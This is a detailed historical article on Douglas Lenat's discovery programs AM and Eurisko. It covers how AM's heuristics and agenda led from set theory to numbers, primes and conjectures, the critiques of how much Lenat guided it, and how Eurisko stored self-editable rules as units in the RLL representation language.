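# AM and Eurisko: Douglas Lenat's Discovery Programs and Their Self-Modifying Heuristics

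## Lenat and the idea of a program that looks for discoveries

AM and Eurisko were computer programs that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) wrote at Stanford University in the 1970s and early 1980s. Both were built to look for new concepts rather than to solve problems set by a user. Each began with elementary concepts and used many rules of thumb to make new concepts from existing ones, try them on examples and keep those that looked promising. AM, finished in 1976, started from sets and arrived at numbers, arithmetic and the primes. Its successor, Eurisko (Greek for "I discover"), also worked in several other fields and is best known for the fleets it designed for a war-game tournament, which Lenat won two years running.

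Eurisko could also create and revise its own rules, which is the main reason people still discuss it. A program that improves its rules for making discoveries might go on to make better discoveries, and then even better rules. Whether Eurisko ever did this depends on what AM and Eurisko produced, and how much of it they produced without Lenat's help.

### Search spaces and heuristics

Suppose a program starts with 100 operations, such as adding two numbers or forming the union of two sets, and can make a new operation by feeding the result of one into another. There are 100 × 100 ordered pairs, so one round yields 10,000 new operations. A second round, starting from all 10,100, yields about 102 million. A program's search space is everything it could reach by its permitted steps, and nearly everything in this one is worthless.

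A heuristic is a rule of thumb that suggests, judges or rules out a step without guaranteeing the result. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1980) uses combining operations to show what makes a heuristic useful. Advice to combine any two operations and study the result applies so widely that it gives no guidance, and Lenat called it "explosive". His usable version requires that both operations already rate as valuable and that much of the first's output be the kind of thing the second takes as input. It also requires either that some conjecture already connect the two or that the second's output mostly be usable as input to the first.

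Other heuristics specify exactly what the program should build. Lenat's 1982 journal paper *The Nature of Heuristics* gives a very small one: if an operation f takes two inputs of the same kind, define g(x) = f(x, x). This rule turns multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling. It turns subtraction into an operation that always gives zero, which is of little use, though the program has still found a true fact about subtraction. Lenat wanted the study of such rules to become an experimental field of its own. He called the field heuretics and credited the mathematician George Pólya with proposing it forty years earlier.

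In a typical search program of the period, such as one for chess, the rules of the game fix the legal moves and the heuristics discard the bad ones, so removing a heuristic leaves more to search. AM had no separate list of legal moves, because its heuristics proposed every step. Removing one therefore made the space smaller, as Lenat (1976) notes in *AM*, his doctoral thesis. AM could reach only what its heuristics, taken together, led to. In 1980 Lenat granted that the heuristics must in some sense encode the discoveries, but he denied that the encoding was deliberate or, even in hindsight, obvious. Much of the later argument about AM is over whether to believe that denial.

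### Programs that edit programs

Lenat wrote both programs in Interlisp, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. A Lisp program has the same form as the data it works on, since both are lists in parentheses. Two lines are enough to show why this matters:

```
(SETQ SQUARE '(LAMBDA (X) (TIMES X X)))
(SETQ DOUBLE (SUBST 'PLUS 'TIMES SQUARE))
```

The first line stores a list under the name SQUARE. The word LAMBDA marks the list as a function, (X) names its input, and (TIMES X X) computes x times x. The second line copies that list, replaces every TIMES with PLUS, and stores the copy as DOUBLE. The copy is (LAMBDA (X) (PLUS X X)), and Lisp can run it at once. Given 7, SQUARE returns 49 and DOUBLE returns 14. The thesis glossary remarks that Lisp functions "are also merely lists" and that a program can therefore easily create and change things that it then executes.

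A small mechanical change of this sort to a definition, a rule or a design is called a mutation. Much of AM's work consisted of mutations, because AM stored the definitions of its mathematical concepts as short pieces of Lisp, and changing the code changed the concept.

### Records, Worth and the agenda

AM kept what it had on each concept in a record with named fields, or slots. (The thesis calls them facets; in Eurisko the whole record is a unit.) Lenat's thesis shows a miniature record for the prime numbers, which looks roughly like this with a few slots left out:

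| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Prime Numbers |
| Definition | numbers with exactly two divisors |
| Examples | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 |
| Failures just outside the boundary | 0, 1 |
| Generalizations | numbers; numbers with an even number of divisors |
| Specializations | odd primes; prime pairs |
| Worth | 800 |

Worth is the program's current estimate of a concept's value, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Heuristics raise and lower it as results come in. The journalist George Johnson reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that in Eurisko's war game, the concept Energy Gun began with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after simulated battles showed how easily armour stopped the weapon. Eurisko also kept records about the slots. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) prints the record for IsA, the slot that lists the classes a thing belongs to. IsA has a Worth of 600, and another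 slot in its record names D. Lenat as its creator.

Most slots start out blank, and filling each blank slot is a task for AM. According to the 1980 paper, AM started with a hundred or so concepts with about 20 slots each, which gave it about 2,000 small tasks. AM kept a ranked list, called the agenda, of the tasks for which some heuristic had given a reason. It repeatedly took the top task and worked on it, adding new tasks to the agenda along the way.

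The thesis gives a sample entry. The task is to find examples of sets, and its priority is 300. Three reasons stand behind it, each with a rating:

- AM has no examples of sets yet (100).
- An attempt to find examples of set union failed for want of sets to try (100).
- AM has just been working on set union (200).

AM turned such ratings into a priority by taking the square root of the sum of their squares and multiplying it by a weighted average of the Worths of the action (weight 0.2), the slot (0.3) and the concept (0.5). For the ratings above, the square root is about 245, compared with a sum of 400, so several weak reasons count for less than one strong one. The priority also determined how much processor time and memory a task got. This task might get 20 seconds and 200 cells, and AM moved on when either ran out.

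This was less thoughtful than it can sound. The reasons were fixed English phrases, and AM could only check whether two of them matched. Lenat also found by experiment that the exact form of the formula hardly mattered. He concluded that any intelligence in the ranking came from the reasons and their ratings. The heuristics produced these, and Lenat had supplied the starting heuristics.

### From physics to Beings

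Lenat earned degrees in physics and mathematics, up to master's level, at the University of Pennsylvania. He told Johnson that both subjects had become too removed from the real world for him, and that he had realized he "would not be the absolute best mathematician in the world". A course in artificial intelligence in 1971 persuaded him to switch to that field, and he went to Stanford the next year.

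His first work there was in automatic programming, the attempt to have a program write other programs from a description of the task. One established approach used logic. The researcher stated the situation as axioms and the goal as a theorem, and the proof yielded a plan or program. The search space grew too fast, since doubling the number of axioms squared the number of arrangements to try. Lenat looked for an approach closer to the way people work and chose a meeting as his model.

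Lenat (1975) describes the result in *BEINGS*. He began by writing a script in which 87 imaginary experts, among them a psychologist, several programmers and a messenger who goes back and forth to the customer, produce a program by talking to each other. He chose a target program similar to Patrick Winston's MIT thesis program, which learned from examples to recognise simple block structures such as arches. He then turned the experts into code modules called Beings, eventually 100 of them. Every Being had the same 29 parts, each answering one standard kind of question, such as "What do you do?" or "When should you take control?" A Being that needed help sent a question to the whole group, and whichever Being recognised it answered.

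The system wrote the target program in five hours, through a 300-page dialogue in which it typed about 300,000 characters and the user about 4,000. The user made about 300 routine choices and supplied 13 crucial pieces of information that the system had not asked for. The finished program was 30 pages long, compared with six for the version Lenat had written by hand.

The program could not depart from the script. Lenat had given each Being only the knowledge it would need in that one conversation, and had filled in just 40 per cent of the 2,900 parts. The Beings had no knowledge of the branches the script did not take, so a user nearly always had to choose as the imaginary customer had. "It was great," Lenat told Johnson nine years later, "except it couldn't do anything else." However, the 1975 paper reports that with four extra Beings the system also produced a program that inferred rules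 of grammar, and with two extra a simple record-keeping program, though only when someone who knew the system was using it.

In 1984, Lenat recalled concluding that a fixed target "makes it too easy to get there". A programmer who knows the answer puts in the knowledge it requires, so the program's success is little evidence of anything else. He therefore wanted his next program to have no fixed target. He would write down beforehand whatever a researcher in elementary mathematics might reasonably know, then run the program without adding anything and see what it found.

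His papers from the time also give a more practical motive. A draft appendix to the thesis, *History of the BEINGS Representation of Knowledge* (1976), blames the system's crippling problems on communication between program and user, and recommends mathematics partly because it avoids the complexities of ordinary language. The thesis gives both motives, saying that Lenat had looked for a science with no specific goal and no need for English.

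### Why mathematics

Mathematics had other advantages. Its data contain no measurement errors. Lenat knew enough mathematics to find many of the heuristics by examining his own habits, and Pólya and others had published more. A researcher in mathematics may also drop a line of work whenever it becomes dull, which suits a program with no assigned problem. Lenat acknowledges in his thesis that each advantage has a drawback. Without a goal, AM might abandon every theory at the first hard obstacle. A small program was also unlikely to find much that was new in elementary mathematics, which people had studied for thousands of years.

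The lack of a set goal created another lasting problem for both programs, because no result could count as right or as a failure. Beings had a target that anyone could check, but AM, as Lenat says, could never succeed or fail in any absolute sense; it would have been acceptable for it to miss numbers altogether and spend its time on sets. Someone therefore has to judge how good the output is, and for AM that was usually Lenat.

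Lenat still had large hopes for the method. In *Computers and Thought Lecture*, an address he gave on winning a prize for AM, Lenat (1977) said his ultimate goals were to take the mystery out of how people create new science and art, and to build programs that extend human mental powers. By 1980 he had added a commercial argument. Companies and laboratories were building "expert systems", programs that gave advice in a narrow field such as medical diagnosis. The slow part was getting the rules from human experts, who often could not put them into words. A program that discovered such rules itself would remove the need to interview experts.

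### Sources and dates

Lenat's own papers are the main source for nearly everything in this history. He built the programs, ran them, chose which results to publish and explained what they meant. The thesis includes long records of AM at work, but he says he "touched up" some of the wording in its main example. Johnson, an outside journalist, based his article largely on Lenat's papers and interviews with him. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, one of two long papers from 1983, presents AM as an experiment in learning with little human guidance, and for decades few outsiders could test that description.

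The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that he met Lenat at the start of the 1980s, asked what had gone into AM and what had come out, and "came away unconvinced". White_Flame, who later found the code, writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* of grand claims and few eyewitnesses. According to that account, others at Stanford could access AM at the time, but Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself and later said he had no copy of either program.

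| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1972 | Lenat arrives at Stanford |
| 1975 | He publishes the paper on Beings |
| 1976 | Stanford accepts the thesis on AM; Lenat conceives Eurisko |
| July 1981 | Eurisko's fleet wins the tournament of the war game Traveller in San Mateo, California |
| 1982 | Eurisko wins again, under changed rules |
| 1982–1984 | Lenat publishes the main papers on the two programs |
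| 1984 | Cyc, his project to write down common-sense knowledge for computers, gets under way at a research consortium in Austin, Texas |
| 31 August 2023 | Lenat dies in Austin |
| November 2023 | White_Flame finds source code for AM and Eurisko in public archives |

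## AM: from sets to prime numbers

AM began with 115 concepts from elementary set theory. Some were kinds of collection. A set has no order and no repeats, a list can have both, and a bag allows repeats but ignores order, so (X Y Y) and (Y X Y) are the same bag. Others were operations, such as forming a union or inserting an element, and tests that return true or false, such as equality. The program had no concept of number or proof. Lenat was aiming for the concepts a child of about four might have. He admitted that he had no formal argument for the selection and had left things out because time and computer memory were short. The heuristics, however, came from adult mathematicians. He thought the best comparison for this combination of a child's concepts and an adult's heuristics was Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who had little education and had to rediscover much of number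 theory on his own.

Lenat put the number of heuristics at 250 in some parts of his thesis and 242 in others, and by 1982 he was putting it at 243. Each heuristic has an if-part, which tests whether the rule applies, and a then-part, which can only propose a task for the agenda, create a concept, or change an entry in a slot.

### Choosing a task and running it

Every concept had about 25 possible slots, and each task on the agenda concerned one slot of one concept. AM carried out a task by gathering and running the rules that might help with it. To speed up the gathering, Lenat had attached each rule to the most general concept it applied to.

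Suppose AM has to check what kind of result it gets from joining three nonempty sets. The record for this triple union has no rules of its own, so AM follows links up to more general concepts, such as Composition and Operation, and uses their rules. Under one of the Operation rules, if all the inputs are of one kind and the record lists the result as a broader kind, AM tests whether the result is always of the narrower kind too. AM runs the triple union on its examples, never gets an empty set, and changes the record to list the result as a nonempty set. The same rule applies to triple intersection, where the test fails.

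AM's upward search found specific rules before general ones, and AM ran them in that order until the task's time or memory ran out. Lenat attached 121 rules to the Any-concept record and none to the record for inserting an element into a set, so much of AM's guidance applied to concepts in general.

Written out in full, the priority formula that ordered the agenda also scales the ratings down by 1,000:

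```
priority = √(R1² + R2² + ...) / 1000 × (0.2·A + 0.3·F + 0.5·C)
```

R1, R2 and so on are the ratings of the reasons, and A, F and C are the Worths of the action, the slot and the concept. If the first factor exceeds 1, AM sets it to 1. Lenat's worked example is the task of checking the examples of primes. Checking has a Worth of 100, the Examples slot 700 and Primes 800, so the bracket is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. Four reasons support the task, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. Their squares add up to 420,000, whose square root is about 648, so the first factor is 0.648 and the priority is 0.648 × 630, or about 408. A fifth reason rated 300 would raise it to about 450. More reasons could never raise it above 630, so a task about a concept with a low Worth keeps a fairly low priority however many reasons support it.

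Lenat tested how much these numbers mattered. When he started all 115 concepts at a Worth of 200, AM made the same major discoveries in the same order but took roughly three times as long. Picking at random among the top 20 tasks also slowed it about threefold. Picking at random from the whole agenda, with the Worths levelled as well and no task ever dropped, slowed it at least a hundredfold. When he replaced the formula with a simple count of reasons, AM never chose certain classes of task. AM could therefore tolerate rough Worths but needed the ratings of the reasons. Each rule that proposed a task computed such a rating with a small function that Lenat had written by hand.

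### From equal lists to numbers

Lenat published two records of how AM reached prime numbers. One lists 256 steps of what he called perhaps the best run overall. The other is a more detailed excerpt with different task numbers, and he touched up its wording. The two records agree on the main steps.

AM's path to prime numbers starts with an early task, finding examples of equal lists. A general rule for finding examples of an operation or test is to run it on randomly chosen inputs, but two random lists are hardly ever equal. Lenat illustrates this with 2 successes against 242 failures. A second rule covers such cases. If AM has plenty of inputs to try, has spent at least ten seconds trying them, and has had some successes but fewer than 5 per cent as many as failures, it should propose a new task to generalize the test. The reason given for the task is that a slightly less restrictive concept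 might be more interesting. That reason is rated at three times the ratio of failures to successes, which here is 3 × 242/2, or 363. Lenat chose the 5 per cent threshold, though he reports that 1 per cent or 25 per cent would have made virtually no difference.

Lenat's 1982 paper gives the rule for generalizing and uses equality of sets as its example. In Lisp, a definition of equality can compare two lists by calling itself on their first elements and again on the rest of each list, and both calls must return true. The rule applies to definitions with two or more such self-calls joined by AND, and it deletes one of them. Deleting the call on the rest of the lists leaves a test for whether they have the same first element. Deleting the call on the first elements leaves a test that steps through both lists without comparing their elements and returns true if they end together, which is how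 AM defined "same size". For example, (A B C) and (X Y Z) pass this test, while (A B C) and (X Y) fail.

It now had a strict test and a looser one for the same lists, and one of the 115 starting concepts, an operation called CANONIZE, takes exactly such a pair as its input. CANONIZE looks for a way f of rewriting lists such that

```
same-size(x, y)  if and only if  equal(f(x), f(y))
```

The function f had to turn lists of the same size into equal lists, and lists of different sizes into unequal ones. AM built an f that replaced every element with the mark T, so (A B C), (X Y Z), and every other list of three elements became (T T T). AM then made a concept of the results, the bags that contain only Ts, and Lenat renamed it "Numbers". Lenat had supplied both the operation that made this step possible and the name that lets readers recognize the result as numbers.

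### Arithmetic and divisors

Once AM had a promising special kind of bag, it could restrict its existing bag operations to that kind. Several of them turned into arithmetic:

| Operation on bags | Example | Result for Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Union | (T T) and (T T T) give (T T T T T) | addition |
| Difference | (T T T T T) less (T T) gives (T T T) | subtraction |
| Deleting one element | (T T T) becomes (T T) | subtracting 1 |
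| Intersection | (T T) and (T T T) give (T T) | the smaller of the two |

In the run that Lenat lists, AM first found multiplication in a batch of operations it had created that replace each element of one collection with something else and pool the results. One of these operations replaces every element of the first bag with a copy of the second. Given (T T) and (T T T), it makes two copies of (T T T) and pools them into six Ts, so it multiplies the sizes of the bags. Most of the other operations in the batch were worthless. AM later arrived at multiplication in three other ways, including repeated addition and pairing every element of one set with every element of another. Each time, it found that the new operation matched the old one, and these coincidences gave multiplication a high Worth.

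Another rule recommends studying the inverse of any interesting operation. For multiplication, the inverse takes a number and returns all the bags of numbers above 1 whose product it is. From 12 it gives (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). AM composed this with a pooling operation because the output of one suited the input of the other, and the result was the concept Divisors. (Pooling these bags gives every divisor of 12 except 1, which the thesis does include in its own examples.)

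Here Lenat gave AM faster procedures as well as names. AM's own procedures for finding square roots, inverse products and divisors were very slow, and the record of the run shows AM getting a better one from the user in each case. Lenat says that AM had no help from the user in this run and that all the discoveries in the thesis come from "totally unguided runs", so he evidently did not count faster procedures as guidance. They did not determine what AM studied next, but they produced the many examples of divisors on which the next steps depend.

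### Primes and two conjectures

AM reached prime numbers through a rule about extreme results. The rule applies when AM knows more than 100 possible inputs for an operation and has obtained more than 10 different outputs, at least one of them an extreme or otherwise special case of its kind. AM should then create a concept for the inputs that lead to each extreme or special output. The Divisors operation outputs sets, and AM already counted sets with zero, one, two or three members as extremes. It therefore created four concepts at once: numbers with no divisors, one divisor, two divisors (the primes) and three divisors. The same rule had produced the concept of disjoint sets, whose intersection is empty, when AM applied it to the intersection of two sets. Lenat stressed this reuse because he thought it unfair to include a rule that could help in only one situation.

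Numbers with two divisors are the primes, but AM had no basis yet for ranking them above numbers with zero, one or three divisors, and it gave them a Worth of only 100. When it looked for examples of each kind, it found none with no divisors, only the number 1 with one divisor, 24 numbers with two and 11 with three. AM then took one of the numbers with three divisors, 49, and found that it was also an example of odd numbers and perfect squares. The other ten were not all odd, but they were all perfect squares. AM took the square roots, and every one had exactly two divisors. Squaring a number with two divisors also gave a number with three in every case it tried. (The square of a prime p has only the divisors 1, p and p².) The Worth of numbers with two divisors rose from 100 to 600, and the user typed an instruction to call them "Primes".

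AM then looked for patterns in the ways of writing a number as a product. Starting from the four bags for 12, it generated 13 conjectures and tested them on its 26 examples. Two survived, one of which was that there is always a bag containing only primes. AM defined an operation that returns just these bags, and a rule for checking operations led it to compare the results with narrower kinds of set. The result for 21, a set whose only member is the bag (3 7), fits both "a set with one member" and "a set of pairs". The result for 8, whose only member is (2 2 2), rules out "a set of pairs". The results for all numbers above 1 were sets with one member, so each of these numbers is a product of primes in exactly one way. The user named this the unique factorization conjecture. It is also known as the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, and AM had no means of proving it.

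AM reached Goldbach's conjecture by treating addition the same way. It listed the ways of writing a number as a sum and conjectured that one of them is always a pair of primes. This is false for 11, so AM weakened "always" to "usually" and created a concept for the numbers that are the sum of two primes. In five seconds it found 18 of them. They included every even number it knew except 0 and 2, and it printed the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

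AM predicted that Goldbach's conjecture would be "cute but useless", which sounds like a mathematician's judgment. Lenat explains in a footnote that when the rule about extremes created Primes out of Divisors, another rule attached a note to the new concept saying that conjectures connecting it with division or multiplication are natural and probably useful. The note covers unique factorization but not Goldbach's conjecture, which is about addition.

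In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had rebuilt parts of AM and Eurisko, instead credits the primes to a rule that forms the overlap of two concepts, in this case factorizations and pairs. He says AM reached Goldbach's conjecture by restricting addition to primes and inspecting the sums. In the run listed in the thesis, that restriction led instead to prime pairs, which are primes that differ by 2. AM ran many times and may have taken several routes, but careful readers could still disagree about which rules produced its best-known results. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna raised this kind of difficulty in 1984 when they questioned the thesis's account of the program.

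### Why CANONIZE worked only once

AM used the powerful operation CANONIZE to move from sets to numbers. According to Haase, it used CANONIZE only this once and could not have used it again to produce other subjects.

He argues that a discovery program can keep going only if it can make new concepts from those it has already made. Lenat's implementation of CANONIZE recognised only a few groupings, those that arise from simple changes to a list, such as reordering its elements or replacing one with another. It could use "same size" because size does not depend on which elements a list has. But the numbers it produced were bags of Ts, which have no order and whose elements are all alike. Such changes reveal nothing more about these bags, so CANONIZE could do nothing further with them.

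Mathematicians also group numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 5, and the five resulting classes have an arithmetic of their own. They can group pairs of whole numbers that have the same ratio, and treating each of these classes as a single thing gives the fractions. Haase expected a properly built CANONIZE to reach both constructions. The version in his own program, Cyrano, was meant to produce the whole class, such as all lists with five elements, whereas AM had produced only a token that stood for it.

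Haase also objected that AM had never connected the token with the class. To AM, (T T T) was one more bag with interesting properties, and Lenat made it the number three by calling the concept "Numbers". Haase conceded that this objection could be dismissed as philosophical, since a program that behaves as if it had numbers might be enough. The objection about CANONIZE's output does not depend on what one thinks a number is, and it better explains what AM failed to do next.

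AM could reach multiplication by four routes, but one of Lenat's experiments supports the view that it had only one route from sets to numbers. When he removed equality from the starting concepts, AM never recovered it or found another way to numbers. Instead, it explored varieties of sets and lists and derived a great many dull facts about them.

### The prize and Ramanujan's numbers

In 1977 AM won Lenat the Computers and Thought Award of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). In his award lecture, *The Ubiquity of Discovery*, Lenat (1977) concluded that heuristics guide everyday problem solving as much as they guide invention in science and art. Haase recalls that AM met with surprise and controversy, and that it seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but he adds that no generation of automated mathematicians followed.

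The result that did most for AM's reputation concerned numbers with unusually many divisors, the opposite extreme from primes. The rule about extremes also led AM to these numbers. Lenat was unhappy to see AM spend time on them, because he was sure that primes were far more valuable. AM defined a number as maximally divisible if it has more divisors than any smaller number, as 12 does with six. It then factored such numbers into primes and found a regularity. Lenat developed this by hand into a small theory, and later learned that Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity. According to the thesis, Lenat's and Ramanujan's further results overlap only in part, and their methods are quite different.

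According to Lenat in 2022, George Pólya noticed the connection. Pólya, whom Lenat called one of his advisers, said AM's results reminded him of something by a friend's student, then searched an old trunk and found the letters. The friend was the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, and the student was Ramanujan. The overlap with Ramanujan appears in Lenat's 1976 thesis, but the trunk story comes from his recollection 46 years later. Pólya is not among the five committee members thanked in the thesis.

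The episode shows AM at its best. The program picked out a concept that Lenat would have passed over and found a pattern, but Lenat supplied the theory. He wrote that AM's very best ideas came "to full fruition" only when a person developed them, and he thought this kind of partnership might be the best use for such programs.

### The falling hit rate

A run took about an hour of processor time and ended when the computer ran out of memory. By then AM had about 300 concepts, nearly 200 of them new. Lenat judged about 130 of the new concepts acceptable and about two dozen significant. His standard for "acceptable" was lenient, since it required only that one could defend AM's reasons for looking into a concept. He called the other sixty or seventy "real losers". Elsewhere in the thesis he estimates 25 winning concepts and 100 acceptable ones, and in 1982 he said that about half were reasonable.

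These averages hide a steep fall. Johnson reports that the hit rate dropped from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent once AM had made its first 200 or so discoveries. (The higher figure is 125 out of 200, which fits the estimate of 25 winners and 100 acceptable concepts.) AM began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even, of which there are none. It isolated the even primes, of which there is one. It also found that 3, 5 and 7 are the only three primes in a row at intervals of 2, but had no idea why. (One of any three such numbers is divisible by 3.)

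Lenat attributed the decline to the distance between AM's concepts and its rules, which he had written for sets. By the time AM reached prime pairs, it had defined them using primes, primes using divisors, divisors using multiplication, multiplication using addition, and addition using the union of sets. Only the last concept in this chain had rules of its own, and it had only a few. The most general rules still applied to everything, but AM had nothing like common sense about arithmetic. It had to create the concept of a number that is both odd and even and then look for examples, whereas a person sees at once that there are none.

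If this was the problem, rules about numbers should have helped. Lenat wrote some and added them by hand, but Johnson reports that the hit rate rose only slightly. Johnson does not say how much it rose or how many rules Lenat added, so the trial supports the explanation weakly at best.

A second trial involved plane geometry. In the thesis, Lenat describes giving AM a few geometrical concepts, such as lines, angles and triangles, and no new rules. AM did fairly well, arriving at concepts including congruent and similar triangles. He took this as evidence that its rules were general. Six years later he used the geometry work to argue the opposite. He wrote that AM soon floundered there, as it had in number theory, and that rules written specially for geometry delayed this failure. Both accounts can be true, since general rules may be enough for the first steps in a new field and fail soon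 after. The later account emphasizes the need for new heuristics, which Lenat by then wanted to stress. With John Seely Brown, he later added another explanation for AM's success, that small edits to Lisp code suit elementary mathematics.

Adding rules by hand for each new field would have defeated the purpose of the experiment, so AM would have had to write them itself. It could barely do so. When it created Primes, for example, it did little more than fill in a ready-made template for judging conjectures about the new concept. Lenat partly blamed his own decision to let the if-part of a rule be almost any Lisp code that ran quickly and changed nothing. This made the rules easy for him to write but very hard for AM to analyse or imitate, and he had not foreseen when he designed AM that it would need to do either.

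## How Eurisko stored its rules so that other rules could change them

When Lenat began Eurisko in 1976, he expected AM's rules to make new heuristics out of old ones, just as they had made new mathematical concepts out of old ones, but for years they did not. Each rule still had one if-part and one then-part, many of them over a page of Lisp, and Lenat reports that letting rules work on each other produced terrible results.

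Eurisko's rules became better at changing one another as Lenat and his colleagues divided them into small, labelled pieces. A rule could then find the piece it needed in another rule, identify its purpose from the label, and change it without altering the rest.

### One kind of record for everything

Eurisko's units were records much like AM's, but Eurisko stored more of itself this way. It had units for weapons and numbers, and also for each heuristic, each kind of slot, each known user and the procedure that decided what to do next.

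Lenat's group wrote 146 units for the war game Traveller. This is part of the one for the energy gun:

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj |
| AttackInfo | EnergyGunAttackInfo |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 |
| Worth | 100 |
| InitialWorth | 500 |
| MyWorth | 400 |
| MyInitialWorth | 500 |
| MyCreator | DLenat |
| MyTimeOfCreation | 4 June 1981, 16:19:46 |
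| MyModeOfCreation | EDIT NucMissile |

Most entries are the names of other units. AttackInfo, for instance, leads to a unit with tables of the gun's chances of hitting. The Rarity entry means Eurisko had recently examined nine weapons and found that one was an energy gun. Lenat had made the energy gun's unit by editing the one for nuclear missiles.

The unit has two measures of value. Worth is the value of energy guns on a ship, and it fell after the simulated battles. MyWorth is the value of the unit to Eurisko, which depends on such things as how little processor time the unit has wasted and how many changes to it have proved fruitful. MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 because Eurisko had spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and had found almost nothing. A useless weapon could still have a high MyWorth if studying it led to good designs.

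The falling Worth also led Eurisko to a new rule that a weapon which cannot hit anything at one range is probably not worth carrying in large numbers. Energy guns cannot hit at long range, but they were failing mainly because armour stopped them. Eurisko had misread the evidence, but Lenat still thought the rule was good.

The prefix My marks a fact about the unit itself rather than the thing it describes. A slot called Creator would name the inventor of the energy gun, while MyCreator names whoever made the unit. Lenat shows why such care was necessary with the statement that the size of ships is large. He lists six possible meanings, including that every ship is large, that there are many ships, and that the units for ships take up a lot of memory. Eurisko had a separate place to store each one.

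Greiner (1980), in *RLL-1*, a report on the language underneath Eurisko, explains why one unit holds both facts about its subject and facts about the unit itself. His example is a unit for the composer Carl Philipp Emanuel Bach, who was born in 1714, while the unit was created in October 1980. Strictly, the creation date belongs in a second unit that describes the first, but that unit would have its own creation date, which would need a third unit, and so on without end. Marking facts about the unit with a prefix avoided this. It also let Eurisko's rules look for patterns in the program's history, such as what had become of all the units that a particular heuristic had created.

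### A language that describes itself

A unit for a kind of slot defined how Eurisko used that slot. The unit for IsA had Examples in its Inverse slot, so when Eurisko added DefensiveWeaponType to the IsA slot of EnergyGun, it also added EnergyGun to the Examples slot of DefensiveWeaponType. Another slot, MakesSenseFor, specified which units could have that kind of slot. Anything could have an IsA slot, but only a unit with a procedure attached could have a slot for the kinds of input and output it handled.

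This arrangement came from RLL, the Representation Language Language, which Lenat built at Stanford with Russell Greiner and Greg Harris. *A Representation Language Language* (Greiner and Lenat, 1980) presented it. Greiner writes that researchers at the time would write a language to store one project's knowledge, find that its fixed assumptions did not suit the next project, and start again. RLL was meant to end this cycle by making the parts of the language into units that anyone could edit. Greiner asked readers to pronounce the first version, RLL-1, as "RLL negative one" because it did not yet meet his own definition of a representation language language.

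His main example defines a new slot, Father, for a set of units about the Bach family that so far record only mothers and husbands:

```
Name:           Father
IS-A:           AnySlot
HighLevelDefn:  (Composition Husband Mother)
```

The last line defines a person's father as the mother's husband. Suppose a user asks for the father of Carl Philipp Emanuel.

1. RLL looks in the Father slot of his unit and finds nothing.
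2. It looks in the Father unit for a procedure that computes fathers, and finds nothing there either.
3. It uses a general procedure, itself stored in a unit, to turn the definition into a short Lisp function. The function gets the entry in a person's Mother slot and then the entry in that woman's Husband slot.
4. It stores this function in the Father unit and runs it. The Mother slot leads to Maria Barbara, and her Husband slot leads to Johann Sebastian.
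5. It stores Johann Sebastian in the Father slot of his son's unit.

If the user asks for the same person's father again, RLL retrieves the stored answer at once. If someone changes the entry for the mother, RLL deletes the stored father, which may now be wrong. RLL also infers from the definition of Father that any person can have a Father slot and that the entry must be a single man. To allow a woman several husbands, a user changes one entry in the Husband unit from "single entry" to "set of entries". RLL then converts the existing husband entries and changes Father to match, because Father is defined in terms of Husband.

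The operation that reads a slot has a unit too, and this nearly caused an endless loop. To read any slot, RLL must first look up how to read it in another slot, called ToGetValue. But to read ToGetValue, it must first read the ToGetValue slot of ToGetValue. Greiner prevented the loop by writing the value of that last slot directly into the program, so the language could describe almost all of itself but needed some ordinary code to get started.

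When a rule in Eurisko read a slot, it could also specify the purpose and set limits on time, memory and questions to the user. Lenat had noticed that AM's rules read slots for different reasons: one needed only to check whether there were any entries, another needed the number of entries, and another needed the complete list, regardless of the resources required.

### Dividing a rule among slots

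Lenat and his colleagues found a good set of slots for heuristics by looking for code that many rules shared. For example, many rules printed a message just before they finished, so the researchers defined a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the messages there and deleted the printing commands from the then-parts. They did the same with other kinds of tests and actions until no rule had a general if-part or then-part. After that, a test or action that fitted none of the slots was a sign that they needed a new slot.

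Divided among slots of this kind, the rule that defines g(x) = f(x, x) might look as follows:

| Slot | Purpose | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| IfPotentiallyRelevant | quick first check | f is an operation AND f has two inputs |
| IfTrulyRelevant | slower, full check | f is interesting AND its two inputs are of the same kind |
| IfEnoughTime | check on resources | ten seconds are left |
| ThenDefineNewConcepts | make new units | define g(x) = f(x, x) |
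| ThenConjecture | propose a regularity | g may always give the same result, as x − x does |
| ThenFinallyPrint | inform the user | print the name of g |

A slot's name indicated a good deal about its contents. An entry under ThenDefineNewConcepts was a series of commands for creating units, usually by copying an existing unit with some changes, and took about ten seconds per new unit. A rule changing such an entry did not have to work this out from the code. Each piece of code was also only a few lines long, so a small mechanical change was more likely to produce something sensible.

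Other slots recorded how the rule had performed. ThenConjectureRecord, for example, counted how often Eurisko had run the rule's ThenConjecture slot, and a companion slot counted how often doing so had stopped the rule with an error. Greiner also mentions slots for a rule's average running time and for how it was created. A rule evaluating another rule could therefore read the other rule's instructions and past results in the same unit.

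One disadvantage was that running many small pieces one by one takes longer than running a single program. Greiner proposed letting Eurisko combine a settled group of rules into one fast piece of code, keep the separate rules for editing, and discard the fast version whenever a rule changed. As of October 1980, nobody had begun writing the procedure for combining the rules.

### Topics, tasks and rules

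Eurisko worked by choosing something to do, doing it and reviewing the result. One unit described this cycle in general, and three more specific units described nested versions of it. In the outermost cycle, Eurisko chose a topic, such as games or number theory. In the next, it chose a task within that topic, such as finding primes that read the same backwards. In the innermost, it chose a rule that might help with the task.

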